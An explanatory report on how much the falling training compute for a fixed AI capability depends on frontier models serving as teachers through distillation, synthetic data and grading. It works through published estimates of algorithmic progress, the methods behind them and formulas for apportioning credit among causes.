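# How much of the falling cost of a given AI capability depends on frontier models as teachers

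## What does it mean for a cheap model to depend on a frontier teacher?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, and training one takes a very large amount of computation. A few years later, other developers can usually match what it did for a small fraction of the cost, partly because of cheaper chips and better training methods. They may also train the new model (the student) on material that another, often stronger, model (the teacher) has produced or judged. A cheap model depends on a frontier teacher to the extent that its developer would have needed more computation to reach the same capability without one.

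### How a capability becomes cheaper

OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing to train in 2020. Two years later, Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) cite this drop as an example of a general pattern in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Analysts track such drops by fixing a capability, for instance as a score on a benchmark, and finding what the cheapest way to reach it costs at each date. That cheapest way is called the trailing edge.

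The computing cost of a training run is the number of operations multiplied by the price per operation. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and researchers count them in FLOP (floating-point operations). Hardware determines how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations yield. If the price per operation halved between GPT-3 and Mosaic's version, which is roughly the long-run pace for AI chips, a tenfold fall in cost would mean that Mosaic needed a fifth of the operations. The tenfold figure comes from Mosaic, but the halving is an assumption made for illustration.

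A teacher can change the number of operations a student needs, but not the price of chips. Better algorithms and better data from people, such as answers written by paid experts, can also change the number of operations, so the teacher's contribution is hard to distinguish from outside. The research group Epoch AI suspects that much of what analysts have called algorithmic progress comes from better data, which includes both the work of paid annotators and text from other models.

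Some costs seem to have fallen without a teacher. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, and Pilz and colleagues attribute the drop to hardware and algorithms alone. But a teacher was essential for DistilBERT, a compact version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

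The 3% leaves out the training of BERT itself. Whether to count it depends on whether the developer has to train the teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that, up to a certain amount of compute, learning from a teacher beats ordinary training if the teacher already exists or will serve many students. If a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training is the better use of the same compute. A follower who can use somebody else's finished model has to pay for querying the teacher but not for training it.

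These are all training costs, which can move in a different direction from the cost of running the finished model. Training compute grows with both the size of the model and the amount of text it trains on, while the compute for each token of output (a word or piece of a word) depends mainly on size. A developer can therefore train a small model for longer, making it cheap to run but not especially cheap to train. The smallest model in Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) roughly matches the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter model with a tenth of the parameters (the numbers that training sets). That makes each token cheaper to produce, but we can't infer from it how much computation went into training the small model. Gemma 4 models can also write out their reasoning before answering, so longer answers may offset some of the saving.

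### The routes by which a teacher enters

Teachers were originally used to make models cheaper to run. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes how to transfer what a large model has learned into a small one that can serve many users. In this method, called distillation, the small model is trained to match the probabilities the large model gives to every possible answer. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of showing a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance it gives to a carrot. These ratios among wrong answers carry information about how the large model generalises that a bare label lacks. On a test with handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 after training that also matched a larger network's probabilities, compared with 67 for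 the larger network.

A language model likewise computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each position in a text. In ordinary pretraining, the long first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model to give a high probability to the token that actually came next. Distillation adds the teacher's full list of probabilities as a target. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, write the quantity to be minimised as:

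loss = (1 − α) × (error in predicting the true text) + α × (divergence from the teacher's probabilities)

The weight α sets how much the model learns by imitating the teacher, from 0 (ordinary pretraining) to 1 (pure imitation). A mixture generally worked better than pure imitation. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) describes two small models trained by distillation instead of ordinary next-token prediction.

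This route requires access to the probabilities the teacher assigns to every token in its vocabulary at each position in a text. For a passage of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of about 150,000, that is about 150 million numbers, according to Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B+ Models*. Companies that sell access to closed models do not provide the full set. The newsletter Interconnects therefore considers distillation in this narrow sense impossible with a rival's closed model, in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

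Customers of a closed model can get text from it, and a student model can be trained directly on that text. This is **supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** on a teacher's answers, and it belongs to post-training, the later stages that shape a model's behaviour and reasoning. Lambert's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* points out that this is what most people now mean by distillation. The training set can be small. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a large Alibaba model.

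A teacher's answers are more useful when they include the reasoning behind them. Written intermediate steps break a hard problem into easier ones, which can help smaller models in particular, as *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) explains. Closed providers have stopped returning these reasoning traces in full. According to Lambert, developers have responded by trying to recover the hidden traces and by shifting towards open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and whose reasoning is fully visible.

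When a student trained on a teacher's text later writes on its own, one poor token can lead it into a passage unlike anything in the teacher's examples, where further mistakes are likely. Lambert compares this to a known result about imitation learning, in which the accumulated error can grow with the square of the length of the attempt. **On-policy distillation** addresses this problem by having the teacher score every token the student generates. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) gives the score as the logarithm of the teacher's probability for that token minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student gave the token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the score is about −1.4, and training makes the token less likely. If the two probabilities are swapped, the score is about +1.4, and training makes the token more likely.

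The teacher can run on a separate server and may have a quite different design, but in the usual version of the method it must divide text into the same tokens as the student. *Miles v0.1* (2026) states this requirement for its own training software. Lambert thinks it partly explains why the method thrives inside a single company's family of models. Researchers are working on removing the requirement, and *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* extends the method across model families. Even without this requirement, the developer would need the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote.

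Developers also use teacher models to prepare text for pretraining. A model can write **synthetic data** from scratch, such as textbook-style explanations, or rewrite messy web pages into cleaner ones. Interconnects describes most distillation as fairly benign work of this sort, in which a developer uses many tokens of a model's output to refine existing data into a few good tokens. This can take a lot of computation. The makers of Olmo 3, an open American model, used millions of hours of processor time to generate synthetic data, relying on a supercomputer and cloud credits because they did not own enough chips.

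A model can also influence pretraining by **filtering web data**, without writing any of the text. To build FineWeb-Edu, the collection of web pages that Lu and Liu used, researchers had one of Meta's Llama 3 models rate a sample of pages for educational value. They then trained a small classifier on the ratings to filter the rest. A student trained on FineWeb-Edu learns from ordinary web pages, but the teacher's ratings determined which ones. Even Lu and Liu's comparison runs, which used no distillation, depended on a model in this way.

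In **reinforcement learning (RL)**, the student makes its own attempts at a task and training reinforces the better ones. When a program can check the attempts, as with sums or code, grading them needs no teacher. For essays, advice or research plans, developers often use a model as the grader, sometimes with a list of criteria (a rubric) for each task. Lambert puts the cost of one human judgement at between $1 and $10 or more, and that of one model judgement at less than a cent. A teacher can also write the tasks, but the student has to make the attempts. According to Interconnects, the attempts account for most of the computing cost of RL, which limits how much money a teacher can save.

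The last route requires no decision by the developer. People post chatbot answers on forums, in code repositories and on websites, and web crawls collect them. Gemma 4's pretraining data, for example, runs to January 2025, more than two years after the launch of ChatGPT. A developer who has never queried another company's model may still have trained on much of its output. Recent models with no teacher are therefore hard to find, and closing access today would not remove the answers already on the web.

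### Three kinds of teacher

Any of these routes can start from very different models, and only some of those are frontier teachers controlled by a competitor.

The teacher that gets the most attention is a rival's frontier model. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models in breach of its terms. Anthropic said the companies wanted answers to train on and tasks for reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek had also used Claude as a grader. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 of the exchanges, which Interconnects considers too few to make a real difference to DeepSeek's next model. It thinks the millions of exchanges by the other two could meaningfully improve their post-training.

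A developer can also use its own larger model as the teacher. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes how Meta trained Maverick, a model that uses 17 billion parameters at a time, partly on the probabilities of Behemoth, which uses 288 billion. Anthropic calls this practice routine among frontier companies. A developer that owns the teacher has its probabilities, its reasoning and usually a matching tokenizer, so it can use any distillation method. But it also has to pay for the teacher and needs the chips to train it.

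The remaining kind of teacher is an older or open-weight model. Readers can easily overlook a famous teacher's age. AsiaOne describes a February 2026 paper in which researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used OpenAI's GPT-4o to produce training material, when GPT-4o was almost two years old and well behind the frontier. Lu and Liu found that a student improved slightly even when its teacher had the same size and the same amount of training, and that some smaller, less trained teachers also helped. Evidence that a teacher helped therefore does not show that a frontier teacher was necessary. However, an open-weight teacher may itself have learned from a frontier model, in which case its students depend on that model indirectly.

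### Why the difference matters for forecasts

As training costs fall, more people can obtain a given capability, including people who would misuse it. Pilz and colleagues argue that the largest developers will usually reach a dangerous capability first, and that the time available to prepare defences lasts until others can reproduce it. How long that takes depends on what is driving costs down. If the decline depends on frontier teachers, the companies that own them can slow it by refusing customers, hiding reasoning traces or blocking suspicious use, but a company cannot slow a decline that comes from cheaper chips and published methods by restricting its own models.

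Closing access to frontier models would work unevenly. Developers could still train on the outputs of open-weight models they have already downloaded, or of their own larger models, where the supply of chips is the constraint. They could also reuse answers they have already collected. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team can store the answer to one expensive query and train on it repeatedly.

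Governments and companies are already acting on beliefs about how much cheap models depend on frontier teachers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In November 2026, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reported that the Chinese company Z.AI had missed the planned release of its next flagship model. One source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. The same source expected new American limits on overseas computing to delay the model further, so even in this case it will be difficult to separate the effects of losing teachers from those of losing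 chips.

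## How fast is the training compute for a fixed capability falling?

The training compute needed for a fixed capability is probably falling severalfold each year. In a 2026 overview of the evidence, Epoch AI gave a best guess of 10× a year, meaning that a developer today would need a tenth of the operations used to train an equally capable model a year ago. The 80% interval runs from 2× to 50×, and the author warned that the guess might change from one day to the next. Later that year, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates of AI efficiency and got about 2.5× a year, though that figure is mainly about the compute used to run models. Tadepalli noted that existing sources differ by an order of magnitude.

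Researchers disagree partly because the data are poor. An analyst needs a release date, a measure of capability and an estimate of training compute for every model, but developers often keep the compute secret, and benchmarks soon become too easy to be useful for comparing models over many years. Researchers also disagree about how to treat models that learned from other models. Those who count the benefit of that learning are measuring catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match what an earlier model could already do.

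### Pretraining from 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, studied more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. Their fixed capability was a given level of accuracy at predicting the next token in Wikipedia articles and in an older collection of text, the Penn Treebank. They started from a known formula for a model's prediction error, or loss:

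L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The other letters are constants, and E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. Ho and colleagues added the assumption that parameters and tokens each become more effective at a steady exponential rate. Fitting this version to the data showed how much smaller N and D could be in a later year for the same loss. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the reductions in N and D multiply to give the reduction in compute.

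"Algorithmic progress in language models" found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months (95% interval roughly 5 to 14 months), or fell by close to 3× a year. The paper also used a more direct method, comparing three well-known models with later ones that performed about as well on less compute. The halving time was 14.9 months at the level of Nvidia's Megatron-LM, 6.9 months at that of DeepMind's Gopher and 5.9 months at that of OpenAI's GPT-2, or between just under 2× and about 4× a year.

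The formula has no term for teachers. If a teacher improved the training text, each token would be more effective, and the fit could not distinguish this from a better algorithm. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell better data from better use of data. Most of their models came out before ChatGPT, so text from strong language models probably contributed little, but we can't treat 3× as a rate measured without teachers. The 3× figure also leaves out post-training.

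The formula has another weakness, which is that it gives all developers equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows what can go wrong when they differ. If we ignore model size and the irreducible error E, the relationship becomes:

ln L = constant − β ln D − β_year × (years elapsed) − βε

Here ε is a developer's hidden advantage over the average for its year, and the rate of progress is β_year divided by β. If developers with better methods also train on more data, their methods and their data both lower their loss, but the analyst sees only the data and attributes the whole reduction to it. The estimate of β is then too high and the estimated rate of progress too low. If developers with better methods train on less data, data looks less useful than it is, so the estimate of β is too low and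 the estimated rate of progress too high. Whitfill proves that the bias in the estimated rate of progress has the opposite sign to the correlation between data and hidden advantage, under mild conditions and as long as any negative correlation is not too strong.

It is unclear whether the correlation is positive or negative. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, but a company that is already ahead has less need to gather more data. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5 and as 93% when it was −0.5. When researchers hold methods fixed and vary only the data, they find a β of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Taken at face value, this gap would mean that Ho and colleagues overstated the growth rate about ninefold; 3× a year, for example, would shrink to about 1.13×. Whitfill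 calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values could differ for many other reasons, such as the scale of the models.

Access to a strong teacher could be one of these hidden advantages. A follower can reach a low loss with little data because another model wrote or selected that data, and this fits the pattern that inflates the estimate. Whitfill thinks the general problem affects almost every attempt to infer progress from published models, and suggests experiments that randomly assign compute or methods.

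### The cheapest model at each score

In December 2025 the researcher Aaron Scher estimated catch-up progress for 2023 to 2025 by a simpler route, which Epoch AI calls the "lines on a graph" approach. Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability from the Intelligence Index, a composite score that then averaged ten benchmarks. The testing company that publishes the index explains it in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The procedure has four steps:

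1. Pick a score, such as 30, and find the first model in the data that reached it.
2. Move forward in time, keeping each model that reached the score with less training compute than any model before it.
3. Plot the compute of these models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and draw the best-fitting line. Its slope gives the yearly fall for that score.
4. Repeat for other scores, five points apart, and combine the slopes.

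The median slope was 16× a year. An average using Scher's own weights, which favour scores backed by more data, was 57×. After considering other research, Scher settled on 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

Most of the individual scores gave estimates between 6× and 70×, but a score of 45 gave about 30,000×. The first model in the data to reach 45 was xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with much less, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Algorithms didn't improve that much in a week, so the drop mostly reflects how much compute xAI had used. A critic suspected that Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model were driving the overall result. Scher removed both, which lowered the weighted average from 57× to 44× and left the median at 16×.

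Errors in the compute estimates are harder to deal with. Because the procedure selects for the lowest compute, a model whose compute is badly underestimated can set the line, while one whose compute is overestimated usually drops out. Scher's early drafts gave rates of around 200× because of a few wrong entries, which Scher then corrected by hand. Many closed models are missing because only their developers know how much compute they used. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level before Grok 3 did, and if it also used less compute, including it would make the line less steep.

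Scher also checked the result against two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, plus a tenth for post-training, its training took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, beat it with about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an elevenfold reduction. At 60× a year, that reduction should take 7.1 months, so the pair fits the faster estimate well. However, Alibaba trained the newer model partly on the outputs of larger Qwen3 models, and Scher's figure leaves out the compute for those teachers. The newer model also generated about seven times as many tokens on the same tests.

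### One scale for many benchmarks

The slower estimates for the same period come from a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted to compare models that had never taken the same tests. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted one formula to all of them:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

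C is the model's capability, and D is now the benchmark's difficulty rather than an amount of data. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that share no benchmark can still be placed on the same scale if other models' scores connect the benchmarks they took.

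To turn capability into a rate of progress, they related it to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

In this equation, k is the capability a developer gains by adding compute alone, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ in size but share the same training recipe. The average was 0.168. With k fixed, b can be calculated for other models, and it rose by 0.297 a year among those that set new capability records. A developer still using last year's methods would have to raise ln F by 0.297 / 0.168 to keep up, which means using about 6× as much compute.

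The result depends heavily on k, which is estimated from only twelve models. The Llama 2 value alone gives 4× a year and the Llama 3.1 value gives 20×, and the confidence intervals together range from 1× to 50×. The equation also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which may not be true. As a check, Ho and colleagues used a direct method much like Scher's. They got 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×, and put the result in an appendix because they considered it less reliable. Scher was not convinced that it is less reliable, since the direct method uses more models than the twelve behind k.

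### Leaving distilled models out and putting them back

The 6× figure excludes models that Ho and colleagues knew to be distilled. They wanted to relate a model's capability to the compute in its own final training run, but a distilled model also benefits from the compute used to train its teacher. Counting only the student's training run would make DistilBERT look like a huge advance in efficiency. Ho and colleagues had similar concerns about models trained on large amounts of synthetic data.

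When they put the distilled models back, the estimate was about 5× a year instead of 6×. Adding these models also gave them a fourth family, Qwen 2.5, for estimating k, so the two runs differ in more than one respect. The results for each Llama generation make a cleaner comparison, because k stays the same:

| Source of k | Distilled models left out | Distilled models put back |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 5× | 5× |
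| Llama 2 | 4× | 3× |
| Llama 3.1 | 20× | 20× |

Studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast rates of progress, which seems at first to be evidence against a large role for teachers. Because of these findings, Epoch AI is not fully convinced that better data explains most of the progress.

However, Ho and colleagues could remove only the models they knew were distilled. They say that developers often do not disclose distillation, and that even a frontier model such as OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from the larger GPT-4.5. They also think many recent models trained on synthetic data, but they could not find out how much or decide how much should count as distillation. The remaining group therefore probably includes many models that had teachers. If so, the two results would be similar even if teachers saved a great deal of compute.

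Another difficulty is that the comparison concerns how fast training compute falls. If having a teacher had always cut a developer's training compute to a fifth, compute would still fall at the same yearly rate for models with and without teachers. Putting distilled models back into the comparison would raise the measured rate of decline only if teachers had become more helpful or more common over the period.

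The estimates are also too imprecise to reveal a moderate difference. With distilled models included, the 95% interval for the yearly rise in b runs from 0.0 to 0.5, which means anywhere from no progress to about 20× a year. Teachers could have doubled the yearly rate without it showing in these estimates. The comparison still shows that a handful of openly distilled models did not produce the fast trend on their own.

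Scher considers it unprincipled to exclude these models when measuring catch-up. Developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones, by generating data, distilling or assisting with research, so Scher thinks a forecast of what followers can do should include that help. Scher allows for exceptions, such as Anthropic's reported decision to cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. The argument is a good reason to include distilled models in a forecast that assumes access will continue. But because Scher's 16× to 60× estimate includes them, we can't use it to predict what would happen if access ended.

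### Why the gap between estimates is not the teacher's share

Yearly factors multiply, so dividing Scher's median of 16×, which includes everything, by the 3× from pretraining alone leaves about 5× a year. This 5× isn't necessarily the effect of teachers, because several other changes could account for it.

The biggest other contributor to the leftover factor is post-training that doesn't use teacher models. The Intelligence Index measures finished models, so it includes gains from reinforcement learning and human-written answers as well as from teachers. Epoch AI lists rough estimates of the gains from post-training. Anthropic once put them at 3× a year, without explaining why, and another analysis found that early reasoning models gained the equivalent of about 10× the compute on some math and science tests. Dividing by Anthropic's figure, purely for illustration, reduces the leftover factor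 from 5× to less than 2×. If we also start from Epoch AI's best guess of 10× instead of Scher's 16×, almost nothing is left.

Scher's compute figures also mostly omit post-training, although the scores include its benefits. Scher believes that post-training added less than 10% to the compute of most models in the data, but some, such as Grok 4, used much more. When a developer moves compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, the method counts that compute as saved even though it was still used.

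Reasoning models add a different problem because they score higher partly by writing long chains of reasoning before answering. Their developers have therefore traded some training compute for compute at run time. Scher, who tested these models at their highest reasoning setting, regards reasoning as a genuine algorithmic advance, like the transformer (the network design behind modern language models), and thinks the extra running cost is usually small in absolute terms. The critic replied that training compute used to be a good stand-in for the total cost of a capability but no longer is.

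Developers can also tune newer models to the benchmarks or train on test questions that have leaked onto the web, and both make progress look faster than it is. In version 4.2 of its index, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private test material to 40% to make the scores harder to game.

Even the 3× is an unsuitable baseline, because it describes an earlier period and a different kind of test. It may also include gains from training text that teachers improved. If so, dividing by it would remove part of the contribution we are trying to measure. Dividing would also leave in gains from post-training and reasoning that may not have needed a teacher, so the result could be too high or too low.

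### What happened to Scher's forecast

Scher used the 20× estimate to make a testable prediction. According to Scher's data, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the Intelligence Index on 29 September 2025, after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a year later the least training compute needed to score 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. The critic, who had expected slower progress, predicted about 3 × 10²³ FLOP from the same starting point, a 13-fold fall. The two forecasts were so close that the outcome might not have done much to show which was better.

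The index changed before the year was up. Version 3.0, which Scher had used, ended in December 2025, and its replacement was much harder. The technology news site The Decoder reported at launch that the best models scored 50 on version 4.0, compared with 73 on the previous version. After more revisions, only three of the original ten benchmarks remained by the end of September 2026, one of them in revised form, and together they made up a quarter of the score, according to Artificial Analysis's version history. In October the leading American open-weight model scored 26. A model that reached 65 on the index by then would have been far more capable than the one Scher had in mind.

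The published index therefore cannot show whether the forecast was right. Checking it would require running the original ten benchmarks on the cheapest models available in September 2026 and estimating each model's training compute. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

The starting point may also be wrong. LLMBase's *V3.2 Exp (Reasoning)* lists the model's results on the ten original benchmarks, and they average about 57, not 65.9. According to Artificial Analysis, DeepSeek released a successor, V3.2, on 1 December 2025, and Scher last updated the data on 17 December. The higher score may belong to that later model. If so, the year should have started two months later, which at 20× a year would change the expected compute by a factor of about 1.6. That is small compared with Scher's interval, which spans a factor of 100.

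Epoch AI's capabilities index, which grew out of the Rosetta Stone method, may be a better measure because it can put old and new benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* gives that model a score of 144. An analyst could look for the model that reached 144 with the least training compute by late September 2026, but would need a reliable estimate of that compute and would have to find out whether the model had a teacher.

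## What comparison would isolate the teacher's share?

Published trends show how much compute developers needed with whatever teachers they had. To find the teacher's share, we also need to know how much compute they would have needed without a teacher. Nobody can observe that directly, and it depends on what they would have used instead.

### A formula for the share

Let F be the number of operations it takes to reach a fixed capability at a given date, and let p be the price per operation. Training then costs p × F. The teacher effect at that date is:

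teacher effect = (F without a teacher) / (F with a teacher)

If the first model to reach the capability had no teacher, the teacher's share of the fall in cost since then is:

share = log(teacher effect) / log(total fall in cost)

Suppose a capability cost $100 million at first and $100,000 three years later, a 1,000-fold fall. If a developer without a teacher would need 5× the compute, the teacher's share of the fall is log 5 / log 1,000, or 23%. At 30× the compute, the share would be 49%. Cheaper chips, better methods and human data account for the rest.

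The formula uses logarithms because the causes multiply, so their shares in dollars depend on the order in which we count them. In the 5× case, everything else cut the cost 200-fold, to $500,000, and the teacher cut it another fivefold, to $100,000. If we count the teacher last, it saved $400,000 of the $99.9 million decline, or 0.4%. If we count it first, the same fivefold cut saved $80 million. The logarithmic share is 23% in either order.

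Ho and colleagues used this formula for the transformer in their study of pretraining. They estimated that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which made it responsible for about 20% of a roughly 20,000-fold gain from algorithms over nine years. Their 95% interval ran from 3.3 to 45.7, which would put the transformer's share between 12% and 39%.

The teacher's share also depends on whether we measure the fall in cost or the fall in compute. If the price per operation halved every two years, cheaper chips would account for 2.8× of the invented 1,000-fold fall in cost, and the remaining fall in compute would be about 350×. The 5× teacher effect would then account for 27% of the fall in compute, and the 30× effect would account for 58%.

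The teacher effect may also vary with the size of the training run. It is a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed for the same performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines this gain as a function f(C), where the better method with C / f(C) operations matches the worse method with C. A teacher could therefore cut the compute needed by 10× for a small run and 2× for a large one. If students without a teacher stop improving before they reach the capability, no amount of compute will get them there, and the teacher effect has no finite value.

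### Lower costs and falling costs

Since a constant teacher effect lowers costs without making them fall faster, the formula needs a correction for teachers that were already in use at the start:

share = log(teacher effect at the end / teacher effect at the start) / log(total fall in cost)

With an effect of 5× at both dates, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the teacher explains none of the decline. Three invented histories of the same capability show the difference, with compute in arbitrary units:

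| Year | No teacher | Teacher effect of 4× from year 1 | Teacher effect of 2×, 4×, then 8× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 200 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 1 |

Without a teacher, the compute needed for a given capability falls 5× a year. If teachers reduce it by a constant 4×, it falls 20× in the year they arrive and 5× a year after that. If the teachers' effect doubles every year, compute falls 10× a year throughout, and teachers account for 30% of each year's fall on a log scale.

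A teacher's share of a fall in cost depends on the size of the fall and on how much teachers already saved at the start, so an estimate of the current saving is not enough to calculate it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) offers a weak guess that training on frontier models' outputs saves a developer several times the compute, but less than ten times. If there was no teacher at the start, a 5× saving, for example, would account for 70% of a tenfold fall over one year or 23% of a 1,000-fold fall over three years, measured on a log scale. If teachers already saved 5× at the start, it would account for 0% of either fall.

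The teacher effect could grow because teachers improve, because developers find better ways to learn from them, or with no change in either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes this last kind of growth in the case of the transformer, which replaced an older design, the LSTM. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times as large at the scale of 2025 models as at the scale of 2018 models. An analyst using the LSTM as a baseline would record an extra tenfold gain between those years, even if nobody had changed the algorithm since 2018.

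The training runs needed to reach a fixed capability get smaller over time, so if teachers help small runs more than large ones, their effect will grow. Distillation in pretraining plausibly helps small runs more, since Busbridge and colleagues found that its advantage disappears once the student has enough compute.

### When the teacher overlaps with other causes

So far the teacher effect has been the same whatever else the developer does. In practice, a teacher and a better training method may both make up for messy data, so a developer who has one gains less from the other. Here are some invented compute requirements for a case like that:

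| | Old methods | New methods |
|---|---|---|
| **No teacher** | 1,000 | 100 |
| **Teacher** | 250 | 50 |

Compute falls from 1,000 to 50 in total, a factor of 20. Introducing the teacher first cuts compute from 1,000 to 250, a factor of 4, which is 46% of the total fall on a log scale. If we introduce the new methods first, the teacher only cuts compute from 100 to 50, a factor of 2 and a share of 23%. Both calculations are correct, and there is no reason in the numbers to prefer either order.

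The Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among its contributors, averages each contributor's effect over all possible orders. The teacher cuts compute 4× if it comes first and 2× if it comes second, which averages to about 2.8× on a logarithmic scale, or 35% of the total reduction on that scale. The new methods cut compute 10× if they come first and 5× if they come second, which averages to about 7.1×, or 65%. The two averages multiply to the full 20×, so the shares add up to 100%.

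Some causes reinforce each other instead. Reinforcement learning works only if the student sometimes succeeds, and a teacher's examples can help it get that far. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post whose author works at the AI company Zyphra, describes such examples as helpful but not required. Suppose that a capability takes 1,000 units of compute without a teacher or reinforcement learning, 500 with the teacher alone, 200 with reinforcement learning alone and 20 with both. Starting with both, removing the teacher raises compute 10×, while removing reinforcement learning raises it 25×. On a log scale, these are 59% and 82% of the 50-fold total, which add up to 141%. The Shapley value gives shares of 38% and 62%.

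An experiment that removes one ingredient at a time, known as an ablation, can overstate the ingredients' combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues measured separate gains that multiplied to 21.7×, but a combined gain of only 7.9×.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision*, used Shapley values to divide the improvement in image classifiers between algorithms, compute and data. This method adds the three causes in each of the six possible orders and averages how much each cause contributes. Algorithms accounted for between 25% and 71% of the improvement, depending on which two models they compared. The method needs a result for every combination of causes, so they used a formula fitted to existing models to estimate results for combinations that nobody had trained. To do the same for teachers, an analyst would need to know how well old methods work with a modern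 teacher and how well new methods work without one.

Averaging is a reasonable way to share out credit for past progress, but not to predict what happens if a company closes access to its models. Developers would then lose the teacher and keep everything else, so the prediction should use the effect of removing the teacher from today's recipe, which is 2× in the first example and 10× in the second.

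### What the developer would use instead

"Without a teacher" can describe several situations. In the most extreme one, no language model ever taught another, even through chatbot text that developers picked up from the web by accident. This is the right comparison for explaining the past, but it is hard to recreate. Microsoft recently made a point of training a model to reason without other models' examples. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* expresses moderate scepticism that Microsoft removed all such examples from its training data, because reasoning traces are now all over the internet.

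If access to frontier models ended today, developers would look for substitutes. According to the same post, Western developers already pay data companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor for experts' written solutions, and China has plenty of experts who could do this work. A student model could also generate many attempts at a problem and train on the best ones, which works but uses more compute. The author concludes that Chinese developers would not lose much. A cut-off could have almost no effect at first, since developers could reuse stored answers, but the effect might grow as new capabilities appear that those answers don't cover.

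Teachers could also remain available but stop improving, for example if companies kept their newest models for internal use. Last year's teachers are probably good enough for a capability that frontier models reached two years ago, but they may not help much with one reached last month. The effect of losing newer teachers therefore depends on how old the capability is, and it could be small even if having some teacher is essential.

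A developer might instead have only open-weight teachers or teachers it trained itself. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. If losing closed teachers delayed followers by four months, and compute for a fixed capability falls 10× a year, they would need about 2.2× the compute. This is only an illustration, because the delay to followers may differ from the gap between teachers. That gap could also widen without closed teachers if the developers of open-weight models rely on them too.

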